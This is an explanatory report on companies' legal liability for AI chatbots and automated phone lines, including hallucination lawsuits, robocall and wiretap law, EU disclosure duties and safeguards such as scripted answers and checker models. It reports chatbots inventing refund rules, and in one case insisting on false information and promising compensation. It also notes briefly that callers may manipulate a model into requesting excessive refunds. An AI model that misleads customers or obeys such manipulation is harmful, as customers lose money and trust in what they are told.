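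### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a Chinese user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right. It promised to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain the reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Under Chinese law, software can't make a legally binding promise of its own. The court didn't treat the chatbot's promise of compensation as the developer's either, because the chatbot was not the developer's agent or messenger and there was no evidence that the developer had programmed it to make the offer. The user also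 had no good reason to think the developer had committed itself.

These reasons apply less well to a telephone company's own line. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had not authorised its chatbot to express intentions on its behalf. A telephone company sets up its line to tell customers about its terms. An employee might also plausibly offer to waive a £15 fee, while hardly anyone would expect an employee to offer 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus.

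How much a customer receives can depend on whether a reply counts as a promise or only as false information. The customer who asked about returning her router after 20 days was told that she had 30, when the real limit was 14. Suppose the router cost £90 and she spent £6 posting it back. If the reply was a binding promise, the company owes her a £90 refund. If it was only a negligent misrepresentation, damages aim, as Rivers stated, to put her where she would have been without the false statement. She was already past the limit when she asked, so a correct answer would not have got her a refund either, and she has lost only the £6 postage.

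The false answer would have cost her the whole £90 if she had asked on day 10 and waited because of it. Moffatt would probably have received about the same sum under either approach, because the damages equalled the discount the chatbot had described.

The Chinese user also claimed the false information had misled him, so the court had to choose between two kinds of liability. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The court chose fault-based liability. It classed generative AI as a service because the output has no stable quality that an inspector could check, and it thought strict liability would hold back innovation.

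Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The court considered it technically unrealistic for a provider to review every answer to unpredictable questions on any subject. But it expected providers to use the industry's usual technical measures and to tell users clearly about the limits of the service. Stricter duties apply to illegal content and to services such as health care and counselling.

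This developer displayed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also completed the required security filings and showed the court several layers of safeguards. The court found that the developer had taken reasonable care and that the user had suffered no actual harm.

### Provider and deployer

| | Air Canada | Google, in Munich | OpenAI | Hangzhou developer |
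|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider of a general chatbot | Provider of a general chatbot |
| Who sued | A customer | Two companies described in the text | A person described in the text | A user |
| Reliance or belief | The customer reasonably relied on it | Nobody had to prove it | The only reader did not believe it | The court found no reasonable reliance on the promise |
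| Loss | 650.88 Canadian dollars | Not needed for an injunction | None, as the claimant admitted | None shown |
| Fault | Found | Not required | Not shown | Not found |
| Result | Paid damages | Received an injunction | Won | Won |

A telephone company whose automated line misstates its return period is in much the same position as Air Canada. It knows the correct period, and it chose the system. The Hangzhou court's argument about unpredictable questions would not help the company much, because most callers ask about a limited number of products and rules. The company also has a good deal of control and commercial benefit, and Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from recent Chinese rulings that courts there will expect more care from companies that have more of both.

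Customers don't have to find out who made the model. Rivers never asked who had built Air Canada's chatbot. The tendency to hallucinate may come from the provider, but nothing in his reasoning would let a deployer use this as a defence against its customer. The telephone company could try to recover the money from the provider afterwards, but its success would depend largely on their contract. None of the four rulings deals with such a dispute.

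The Munich ruling is harder to apply to a company that uses someone else's model. The court stressed that only Google could influence the overview and the algorithms behind it. A telephone company can't retrain a model it rents, but it writes the system prompt, supplies the documents and can switch the line off. If the line told callers that a rival was about to shut down its network, a court following the Munich reasoning would probably treat the claim as the company's own statement. The court also thought Google could have compared the overview with its sources. A telephone company can likewise compare a reply with its policies, though it may have no document about its rival.

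### What a warning can do

Warnings helped both companies that won, but neither case depended on them alone. In Georgia, they helped show that Riehl had no reason to believe the accusation. In Hangzhou, they were part of the care the court expected from the developer. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers were always enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of lawsuit would be pointless.

The Munich court gave the same idea much less weight. Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it, and compared users of the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was labelled as AI-generated, but nothing in it indicated that its content might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would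 be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves. The court's view of readers seems realistic, since people rarely click on the sources these summaries cite.

Plaintiffs can also cite a company's warnings against it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters argued OpenAI's repeated warnings proved it knew it was circulating false information. The judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes.

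A company is in a weaker position once it knows about a particular mistake. The Munich court was willing to consider that Google might not have to check an overview until someone complained, but the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. If a telephone company learns on Monday that its line gives the wrong return period and hasn't corrected it by Friday, a general warning will be a poor defence.

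A recorded message that "our assistant can make mistakes" may do little for the company, even before anyone complains, because it doesn't tell callers which answers to doubt. A text message with the exact return terms would be more useful to them and might also help the company in court. It wouldn't guarantee a win, because Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the correct rule and the airline still lost.

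### Liability as for an employee, or only for a lack of care

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the Munich ruling and argues that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and a contract that a human agent signed in its name would bind it. Letting companies blame faulty software would reward them for replacing staff with AI, because they would save money and also escape liability. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may then no longer be profitable.

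The point about incentives is strong, but the comparison with employees leaves open how a court would decide whether a chatbot was careless. An employer is generally liable for an employee's careless statement, even if it chose and trained that employee well. That liability still requires someone to have been careless, and a language model has no state of mind for a court to assess.

A court could ask whether a careful employee would have given the same reply. The company would then lose nearly every time, because a careful employee wouldn't invent a loyalty waiver. Or the court could ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and correcting the system. A company with a low error rate and good records might then win, even though the customer heard the same false rule. Rivers used the language of reasonable care, but he relied on the contradiction on the website and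 the airline's failure to explain it. In practice, his approach is close to the stricter employee test.

The Georgia and Hangzhou judges wanted to avoid a rule that would hold providers liable no matter how careful they were. This concern is serious for general chatbots, because every current model makes some false statements and no known method prevents them all. A provider facing liability for each one might withdraw a service that is more accurate than the alternative. But a standard based on industry practice also has a weakness. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the standard by which a court would judge it.

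The two rules can lead a company to different decisions. Suppose the telephone company's chatbot gives 5,000 wrong answers a month, and each costs customers £20 on average, for a total of £100,000. An extra check would cost £30,000 a month and prevent 40% of these losses, or £40,000. If the company has to pay for every loss, the check saves it a net £10,000 a month. If it only has to match industry practice, and other companies don't use the check, it can skip the check and leave its customers to bear the losses.

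This is a good reason to apply the stricter rule to what a company tells customers about its own terms. The company can look up the right answer, while the customer often has no source she trusts more. Requiring only reasonable care is easier to justify when a general chatbot answers questions about other subjects, as long as the standard rises as the technology improves.

But the choice between the rules matters less if few people claim. If only 5% of the telephone company's misinformed customers claimed, it would pay £5,000 a month even under the stricter rule, and the £30,000 check would save it only £2,000. Moffatt waited about 15 months between applying for the discount and winning the case, and few customers would wait that long over a £15 fee.

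## How compliance exposure grows with each conversation

It is rarely worth suing over a £15 fee. Some laws address this with statutory damages, a fixed sum that a company owes for each violation even if the customer lost nothing. Others let a regulator impose a fine. Under either kind of law, a call can be a violation even if every answer was correct.

A question about opening hours creates few legal duties, but a sales call or a dispute about a charge can create several. The company may have to say who is calling, disclose that the voice is artificial, get consent to record, keep proof of that consent, describe the price accurately, and treat the customer no worse than others.

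Suppose five duties apply to each call, and the telephone company's line meets each duty 99.5% of the time. If the lapses are independent, about 2.5% of calls break at least one duty (1 − 0.995⁵), or 25,000 of the company's million calls a month. But if the script leaves out the recording announcement, every call breaks that duty.

### Calls that the company makes

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 US federal law, forbids many calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The law doesn't define an artificial voice, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the term covers AI-generated voices, because no person is speaking. The FCC also ruled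 out an exception for software that claims to be equivalent to a live agent.

The FCC's rules also require each call to identify the responsible business at the start. If the call contains advertising, the company needs written consent and must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

All this applies only to calls that the company makes, so a line that just answers the phone falls outside the rule. But the same software can easily call customers about late payments or expiring contracts. Automation creates the exposure, because if employees dialled and spoke to the same customers, the rule on artificial voices wouldn't apply, though other telemarketing rules might.

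Suppose the telephone company has American customers and tells its system to offer an upgrade to everyone whose contract ends this quarter. Nobody removes the customers who never agreed to such calls, and the system rings 100,000 of them. The TCPA sets damages at $500 per violation, or $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing, according to Tifft (2025), in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*. With one violation per call, the totals are:

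100,000 × $500 = $50 million

100,000 × $1,500 = $150 million

The higher rate depends on what the company knew. If complaints revealed the mistake after 10,000 calls and the company kept calling, a court might triple the damages only for the other 90,000, for a total of $140 million. Stopping after the first 10,000 would have limited the total to $5 million.

Plaintiffs have begun bringing such claims over AI voices. In July 2026 a proposed class action in Texas accused a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of recruiting clients through AI-generated calls, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

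A defendant could challenge the FCC's ruling because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. But TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) concludes that companies still need consent for AI voices. That seems right, because the ban on artificial voices is in the statute itself. The FCC could also cite a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence" as an artificial voice.

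The requirements that the FCC added to the statute are more vulnerable. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) describes a ruling that the FCC had no authority to demand written consent for prerecorded telemarketing calls. Spoken consent may now be enough for a customer in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, but may leave the company exposed in a state outside the circuit. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Seventh Circuit narrowed the do-not-call rules for text messages in July 2026, but its decision did not change the rule on artificial voices and binds courts in only three states. A company that calls customers nationwide has to track these differences or follow the strictest version everywhere.

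### Software that listens to the call

California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) also covers calls that customers make. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes its three main provisions. Section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 requires the same consent for recording certain mobile and cordless calls. Section 637.2 lets a person sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. If 100,000 calls each involved one violation, damages at $5,000 per violation would total $500 million.

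An automated call centre often sends the caller's voice to another company's software. A caller who hears "this call may be recorded" probably expects the telephone company to keep a recording, but may not expect a second company to analyse it. Courts disagree about when that second company becomes an eavesdropper. Some treat the software like the telephone company's own tape recorder unless its supplier uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others consider the supplier an eavesdropper if it can use the conversations that way, whether or not it does.

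The Northern District of California applied the second view to contact-centre AI in *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz had phoned Verizon, an American telephone company whose call centre used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, and he accused Google of wiretapping the call. In June 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint under an exemption for telephone companies but let him amend it. She allowed the amended complaint to proceed in February 2025. Google argued that it didn't train its models on the calls unless its business customers consented, but Lin found it sufficient that Google allegedly had the "capability" to train on them, according to Goodwin (2025).

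The parties are now arguing about consent. The third amended complaint concerns calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google says these companies gave callers the notice it requires of its customers, which told them that outside service providers would record and assist with the calls (quoted in MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in August that Google can't derive consent from other companies' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). Google filed its reply on 10 September (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right, a notice at the start of a call could protect the company the customer rang without protecting its software provider.

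*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two other rulings on call-centre software. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California also adopted the capability test and let a claim proceed over software that searched calls for phrases and assessed callers' moods. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over live transcription and analysis of calls to dental clinics. That claim relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. RingCentral, the provider, sold an "AI-powered" phone service, so the court treated the analysis as essential to that service. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to favour states with their own wiretapping laws.

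*Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a newer case, comes closer to a fully automated line. A customer says that she called a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent, which took her name and card number, transcribed the conversation and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She says she was told that the call "will be recorded", but not that a separate AI company was involved. Her complaint also quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses conversations for its own purposes. No court has yet tested these allegations. If a court finds the notice inadequate, the same reasoning could apply to every Californian who heard it.

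Liability can also depend on the type of telephone. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge rejected a claim against the pizza chain Papa John's because its outside call centres used internet telephony on computers. Section 632.7 lists landline, cordless and mobile phones, and the judge declined to add to the list. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for defendants, calls the ruling a "powerful shield" but still recommends a recording notice that callers can't skip. That advice is sensible because the ruling doesn't dispose of claims under sections 631 and 632.

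Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello contrasts *Ambriz* with a later Ninth Circuit ruling that routine website tracking caused no actual harm. This requirement is easier to meet for telephone calls than for websites, since the Illinois court accepted secret listening as a real injury even though it dismissed the claim. Bleicher and Landis think Thompson probably sued in state court, under state law only, because state courts can be less strict about injury.

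### From the statutory maximum to a settlement

Real settlements are usually far below these totals. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court gave final approval in October 2026 to a $68 million settlement of a privacy case over Google's voice assistant. The lawyers receive $22.7 million, and 1.49 million claimants get between $2 and $56 each. At California's $5,000 per person, the total would have been $7.45 billion, over a hundred times the settlement. This comparison is rough, because many of those people may have had no claim under California law.

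The telephone company's 100,000 upgrade calls show how the sum can shrink. Suppose the plaintiffs say that none of the customers had consented, and the company contests this. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

| | Calls still at issue | Damages at $500 a call |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' claim | 100,000 | $50 million |
| After the company proves consent for 40% | 60,000 | $30 million |
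| After arbitration clauses remove half of the rest | 30,000 | $15 million |
| Weighted by a 40% chance that the group claim succeeds | 30,000 | $6 million |

A settlement near $6 million would then be reasonable for both sides, before counting legal costs and the risk of trebling.

Consent reduces a company's exposure, but the company needs records to prove that customers agreed. If it can't show when and how a customer agreed, it may have to pay for calls she did agree to. The consent must also cover the actual use. A customer who agreed to messages about her bill may not have agreed to hear an artificial voice selling her an upgrade.

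The last row depends largely on class certification, the court's decision that one case can settle the claims of many people. Without it, few people will pay a lawyer to recover $500. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2026), a court recounts that it had refused certification because it would have had to examine consent person by person. The plaintiffs then continued individually. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania federal court refused to certify a TCPA class because it lacked "ascertainability", a reliable way to identify its members.

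Automation weakens this defence. If 500 employees each ask for consent in their own words, a judge may have to consider the calls one at a time. If software plays the same sentence to everybody, a single ruling on that sentence can decide all the claims, and the system's logs record who heard it. A fixed, carefully written notice is still better than letting the language model vary the wording, even though a mistake in the notice would affect every caller. Some of the model's versions might be invalid, and nobody could check them all in advance.

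Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one customer at a time. MS Law Group's *FCC Makes It Official* links to a report that the Eighth Circuit enforced such a clause in March 2026 against TCPA claims about years-old text messages. These clauses generally don't bind people who never accepted the company's terms, such as someone who now has a former customer's number. Thousands of customers can also file separate arbitrations at once, and the clauses often require the company to pay most of the fees.

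A company that refuses to settle risks a large damages award. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful prerecorded calls, which at $500 each came to $925 million. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial court to reconsider whether the total was unconstitutionally large, but it didn't object to multiplying by the number of calls.

### Duties that regulators enforce

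Something a customer says can trigger a legal duty. Under American rules on electronic payments, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate after a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, even by telephone. If a customer tells an automated line "I didn't send that payment" and it responds by reading out her balance, the bank can miss the deadline because nobody there knows it has started.

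The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, warned about failures of this kind in a 2023 report on banks' chatbots. It estimated that 37% of Americans had used one in 2022, and described customers stuck in repetitive exchanges with no way to reach a person. The report made no new law, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. It has also moved to drop disparate impact, a form of discrimination that doesn't require intent, from its rule on credit, starting with a proposal in November 2025. But the duty to investigate payment errors comes from a statute and a binding regulation, so withdrawing guidance doesn't remove it.

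A disclosure duty in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies to almost every automated line. Providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Act defines "provider" by reference to the whole system, so a telephone company that commissions a line and runs it under its own name can be the provider even if it rents the model.

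The August date was easy to miss because other dates in the Act changed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for "high-risk" uses such as employment and credit to 2 December 2027, according to Net Influencer. COBALT, a law firm, says the transparency duties kept their August date and the European Commission has published guidelines on them. Article 50 also covers emotion recognition, according to Ropes & Gray, so a company whose phone line estimates callers' moods from their voices may need to tell them that too.

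The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG. The maximum therefore depends on the company's turnover, not on the number of calls. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million, whether the notice was missing from a thousand calls or a million. The number of people affected can still influence how large a fine the regulator sets within that limit.

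Regulators appear to have rarely acted against a company over its own automated customer service, and have so far mostly pursued other uses of the technology. In 2024 the FCC fined a political consultant $6 million for falsifying the caller ID on calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI, which sold automated phone agents, over its promises to the businesses that bought them.

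The FCC's latest plans for call centres mainly target human staff abroad. In a March 2026 proposal (FCC, 2026), the agency asked whether customers should be able to transfer to a location in the United States, whether companies should disclose where a call centre is, and whether its workers should have to be proficient in "American Standard English". It hasn't made the proposal final.

### Discrimination by one system

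Discrimination law generally distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others. Under American employment law, a disparate impact claim has up to three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

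If the same test applied to a phone line, the practice might be a rule that callers reach a person only after speech recognition fails three times. The company could defend the rule as a way to control staffing costs. A claimant could reply that connecting callers after one failure would cost little more and help the groups whose speech the software misunderstands most. The company's logs would probably show whether that was true.

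Uniform software can make discrimination claims easier to group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had used their own discretion and there was no common policy to challenge. When one program makes or shapes the decisions, claimants can point to that program as the common policy.

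That is the argument in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and three other applicants say it discriminated against them by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In May 2025 Judge Lin, who is also hearing *Ambriz*, gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People have to opt in to a collective, unlike members of an ordinary class. Lin treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a "unified policy", according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*.

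Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips warns that courts may see a single policy even when employers use the tool differently. Workday can still contest the grouping after the parties exchange evidence. If one employer rejected everyone below a certain score and another ignored the scores, the applicants' experiences would have less in common than the ruling assumed.

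In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and cited two appeals courts that agree, according to HR Dive. Lin allowed the claims and in July refused to let Workday appeal on that point before the case ends. According to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she also refused in June to throw out claims under California law. No court has found that the software discriminates, and Workday says the case has no merit.

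The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley and relied on its own AI guidance, which has since been deleted. The order directs federal agencies, so it can't repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit. Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private claimants.

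A caller whom the software misunderstands can't simply bring the claims Mobley did, because employment law protects workers and applicants. American law protects customers less consistently. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires many businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers, which could help a caller with aphasia whose pauses the software fills with invented words. Some states go further, including New Jersey, which adopted rules in December 2025 that apply disparate impact to businesses open to the public as well as to employers.

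European law is broader on this point. The EU's Race Equality Directive and Britain's Equality Act both cover services and prohibit indirect discrimination, their counterpart to disparate impact. A company can justify a neutral practice if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A speech recogniser that made twice as many errors for one ethnic group could plausibly support a claim. But accents don't correspond exactly to ethnic groups, and the claimant would need data that the company usually holds.

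### What insurers will cover

Many American liability policies already exclude TCPA claims, so the telephone company might have to pay any claims over its 100,000 upgrade calls itself. Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI too. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Large insurers including AIG and W. R. Berkley had also asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

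In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools, including chatbots. The policy pays when a tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. It might not cover a company whose chatbot misled 0.5% of its callers if the insurer had expected that error rate.

The insurers have good reason to be cautious about correlated errors. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim. It should expect to pay about $50 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will usually fall between $20 million and $80 million, and the insurer can set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and their claims always come in the same year, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other.

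## Safeguards for high-volume deployments

If the telephone company's insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the company pays for its chatbot's mistakes itself. The surest way to avoid paying for a refund rule the model invented is to stop the model from writing about refunds.

### Narrow tasks and fixed wording

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, restricts its AI in this way for its most sensitive conversations. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that handles more than two million conversations a month. A central program works out what the customer wants and chooses one of four routes. A conversational bot answers simple questions, and a model with retrieval answers questions about the bank's public information. A regulated matter, such as a fraud dispute, follows a fixed sequence of steps. When a customer's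 words suggest she is vulnerable, a human specialist takes over.

On a fixed route, a language model may identify the request, but ordinary software selects the response. The telephone company's lawyers could write "You can return your [product] within [number] days of delivery", and the software would fill in the product and number from the product database. If the database lists 14 days, the caller hears 14 days every time, because the language model never generates the number.

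Scripted answers only help callers who are routed to them. The program has to sort calls as the old call sorter did, and it can make the same kinds of errors. Suppose 20,000 of the company's million monthly calls concern regulated matters and the program recognises 95% of them. The other 1,000 callers get free-form answers on subjects where the company wanted none. A manager can at least count these errors in a confusion matrix and lower the threshold to catch more regulated calls, but this also sends more ordinary callers through a rigid script.

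Scripts also need upkeep. The Commonwealth Bank moved nearly 700 chatbot topics into its new system, and someone has to notice when a policy change makes one of them wrong. Callers may ask follow-up questions that a script doesn't cover, such as whether the 14 days include the day of delivery. The company then has to let the model explain or pass the caller to a person.

Actions on a customer's account need limits as well. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn of "autonomy creep", in which a company gives its AI one new permission after another without reconsidering who oversees the result. An AI phone line might get permission to change addresses in March and to send replacement routers in June. Together, these permissions would let a fraudster have a router sent to a new address, although nobody approved the combination. A limit works best in the software that carries out the action. For example,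 a refund program that rejects anything over £15 will still do so if a caller manipulates the model into requesting more.

### Retrieval and its failures

Retrieval handles the many questions that no script covers. Software splits the company's documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each one. It converts the caller's question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds those passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The company can then change a rule by editing a document instead of retraining a model.

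The passage that most closely matches a caller's question isn't always the one the caller needs. If someone asks about returning a router bought in a sale, the software may retrieve the general rule on router returns but miss a separate passage containing the exception for sale items. The model then misinforms the caller, even though it reports the general rule accurately.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right passage. Suppose the passage reads "Household customers may return routers within 14 days. Business customers have 30 days." The model can misread this and tell a household customer they have 30 days. It can ignore the passage and answer 28 days because many other companies allow that. Or it can give the correct 14 days and add that the company pays the postage, which the passage doesn't mention. The invented postage offer is probably the hardest error to notice,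 because the rest of the reply is right.

Such additions are common on hard questions. In the HalluHard conversations of 2026, about half of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers lacked support in the cited source, even when the model could search the web. Hintsanen tested simpler cases with older models. When the documents were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o-mini still answered 3 of 10 questions. When two documents contradicted each other, it answered all 10. Telling it to abstain when the evidence was insufficient eliminated all 13 answers. The test was small, but the instruction is easy to add.

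Instructions cannot repair the documents. An executive at one company told van der Meulen and colleagues that it had assumed "all our data was in one place and all the data was good", and then spent "inordinate amounts of time" getting the data to work. To repair its own documents, the telephone company has to find every copy of the returns policy, delete the old ones and make one person responsible for the rest.

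Retrieval can also find documents that callers shouldn't hear about. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe systems that retrieve confidential files that users had permission to open but couldn't easily find. A phone line with access to internal memos might tell a caller that staff can offer half price to customers who threaten to leave. Limiting retrieval to a separate collection of customer-facing documents prevents this, as long as nobody adds the memos to it.

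### Checks by a second model

A second model can compare each reply with the retrieved passages before the caller hears it. It splits the reply into claims, looks for support for each one and blocks the reply if any claim has none. This check should stop the invented loyalty waiver, since no passage mentions one.

The difficulty is that almost all replies are correct, so even a small rate of false alarms produces a great many of them. Suppose the model gives one reply per call and 5,000 of a million replies are false. Here are three settings of the checker, with invented rates:

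| | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False replies caught | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Correct replies blocked | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Total blocked per month | 7,975 | 23,900 | 104,250 |
| Share of blocked replies that are false | 38% | 17% | 5% |
| False replies that still reach callers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Employees needed to take the blocked calls | 4 | 12 | 52 |

Moving from the medium setting to the strict one prevents another 750 false answers a month but requires 40 more employees. That isn't worthwhile for questions about opening hours, but it may be for questions about emergency calls, and the company can use different settings for different topics.

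Real checkers make many mistakes on this kind of task, as tests of the Princeton citation checker and HalluHard's automated judge showed. Neither test measured how many correct replies about router returns a checker would block, so the telephone company would have to measure this on its own calls.

A checker can also miss the same errors as the first model, even if a different company made it. Bad documents can mislead both models. If the help page still lists the old figure of 30 days, the model repeats it and the checker finds that the page supports it. Checking the answer against a different source, such as the product database, would be more useful.

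Ordinary software can catch some invented details by requiring every price, date and number in a reply to appear in the source passages or the database. This rule would stop an invented £15 fee. But it would also block a correct "two weeks" where the policy says "14 days", and it would miss an invented promise such as "we'll waive the fee because you've been with us so long", which contains no number.

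These checks take time, which matters more on the telephone than in a text chat because callers notice a silence of two or three seconds and may start talking again. A company may therefore run only the fastest checks during the call and the others afterwards, when it is too late to stop the caller hearing a false answer.

### Why a human reviewer misses rare errors

An employee could approve each reply before it is sent. At 30 seconds per reply, reviewing a million replies a month would take about 8,300 hours, or 52 full-time jobs. That is almost as much work as having employees write the replies themselves.

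A company that has employees approve AI-generated replies would have trouble telling whether they read them. If one reply in 200 is false, an employee who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time, and the company could detect this only by planting errors. Even a diligent reviewer would have to look up the policy each time, because a false reply usually looks like a correct one. Each lookup could easily take longer than 30 seconds.

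Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, by the British government team behind the writing assistant Assist, says people can check AI properly only if they have enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to challenge it. Its hypothetical example is Sarah, a manager who has to review an AI tool's scores for job applications. She changes none of them, because each comes with a plausible reason and she assumes her employer wouldn't supply an unreliable tool. If all her colleagues do the same, the review becomes a "tick box" exercise, but the organisation still believes it has a safeguard.

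Sarah is fictional, and the toolkit relies on such thought experiments because there are few past cases to learn from. Her behaviour is still plausible, because people in the experiments on trust were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some organisations interviewed by van der Meulen and colleagues ask employees, "Do you have the expertise to challenge the output?" and don't let those without it use generative AI. Most customers who ring about a refund don't have that expertise.

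Reviewers are more useful when another safeguard has already selected the replies they read. At the medium setting in the table, about one blocked reply in six is false, so reviewers find errors often enough to keep looking for them. But they never see the 1,000 false replies that the checker lets through.

### Abstention and the hand-off

Handing a caller to a person is sensible if the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of the employee's time:

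(*p* − *h*) × *C* > *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the model's answer is false, *h* is the chance that the employee's answer is false, *C* is the cost of a false answer and *H* is the cost of the hand-off. Suppose a hand-off costs £4 and employees are wrong 2% of the time. The company should then hand over the call when the model's chance of error exceeds 22% if a false answer costs £20, or 2.8% if it costs £500. When employees are no more reliable than the model, a hand-off always costs more than it saves, though a caller may still want to speak to a person for other reasons.

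The company doesn't know *p* for any single reply, so it must use a rough substitute, such as the error rate for that type of question or the agreement between two attempts at an answer. Every such method also blocks some correct answers, as asking twice did in the consistency experiment.

Hintsanen tried to reduce this loss by combining an instruction to abstain with the support-deficit score, blocking a reply if the model abstained or the score was too high. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then gave no hallucinated answers in the main test. But the instruction alone had achieved the same result, and the combination still blocked replies to one in ten answerable questions.

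The score was more useful with a weaker model. On 100 questions without documents, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, while the score blocked all 100 answers. This was a fairly easy test for the score, because one of its three parts measures overlap with the documents and is zero when there are none. Still, a company that uses a small model to save money shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

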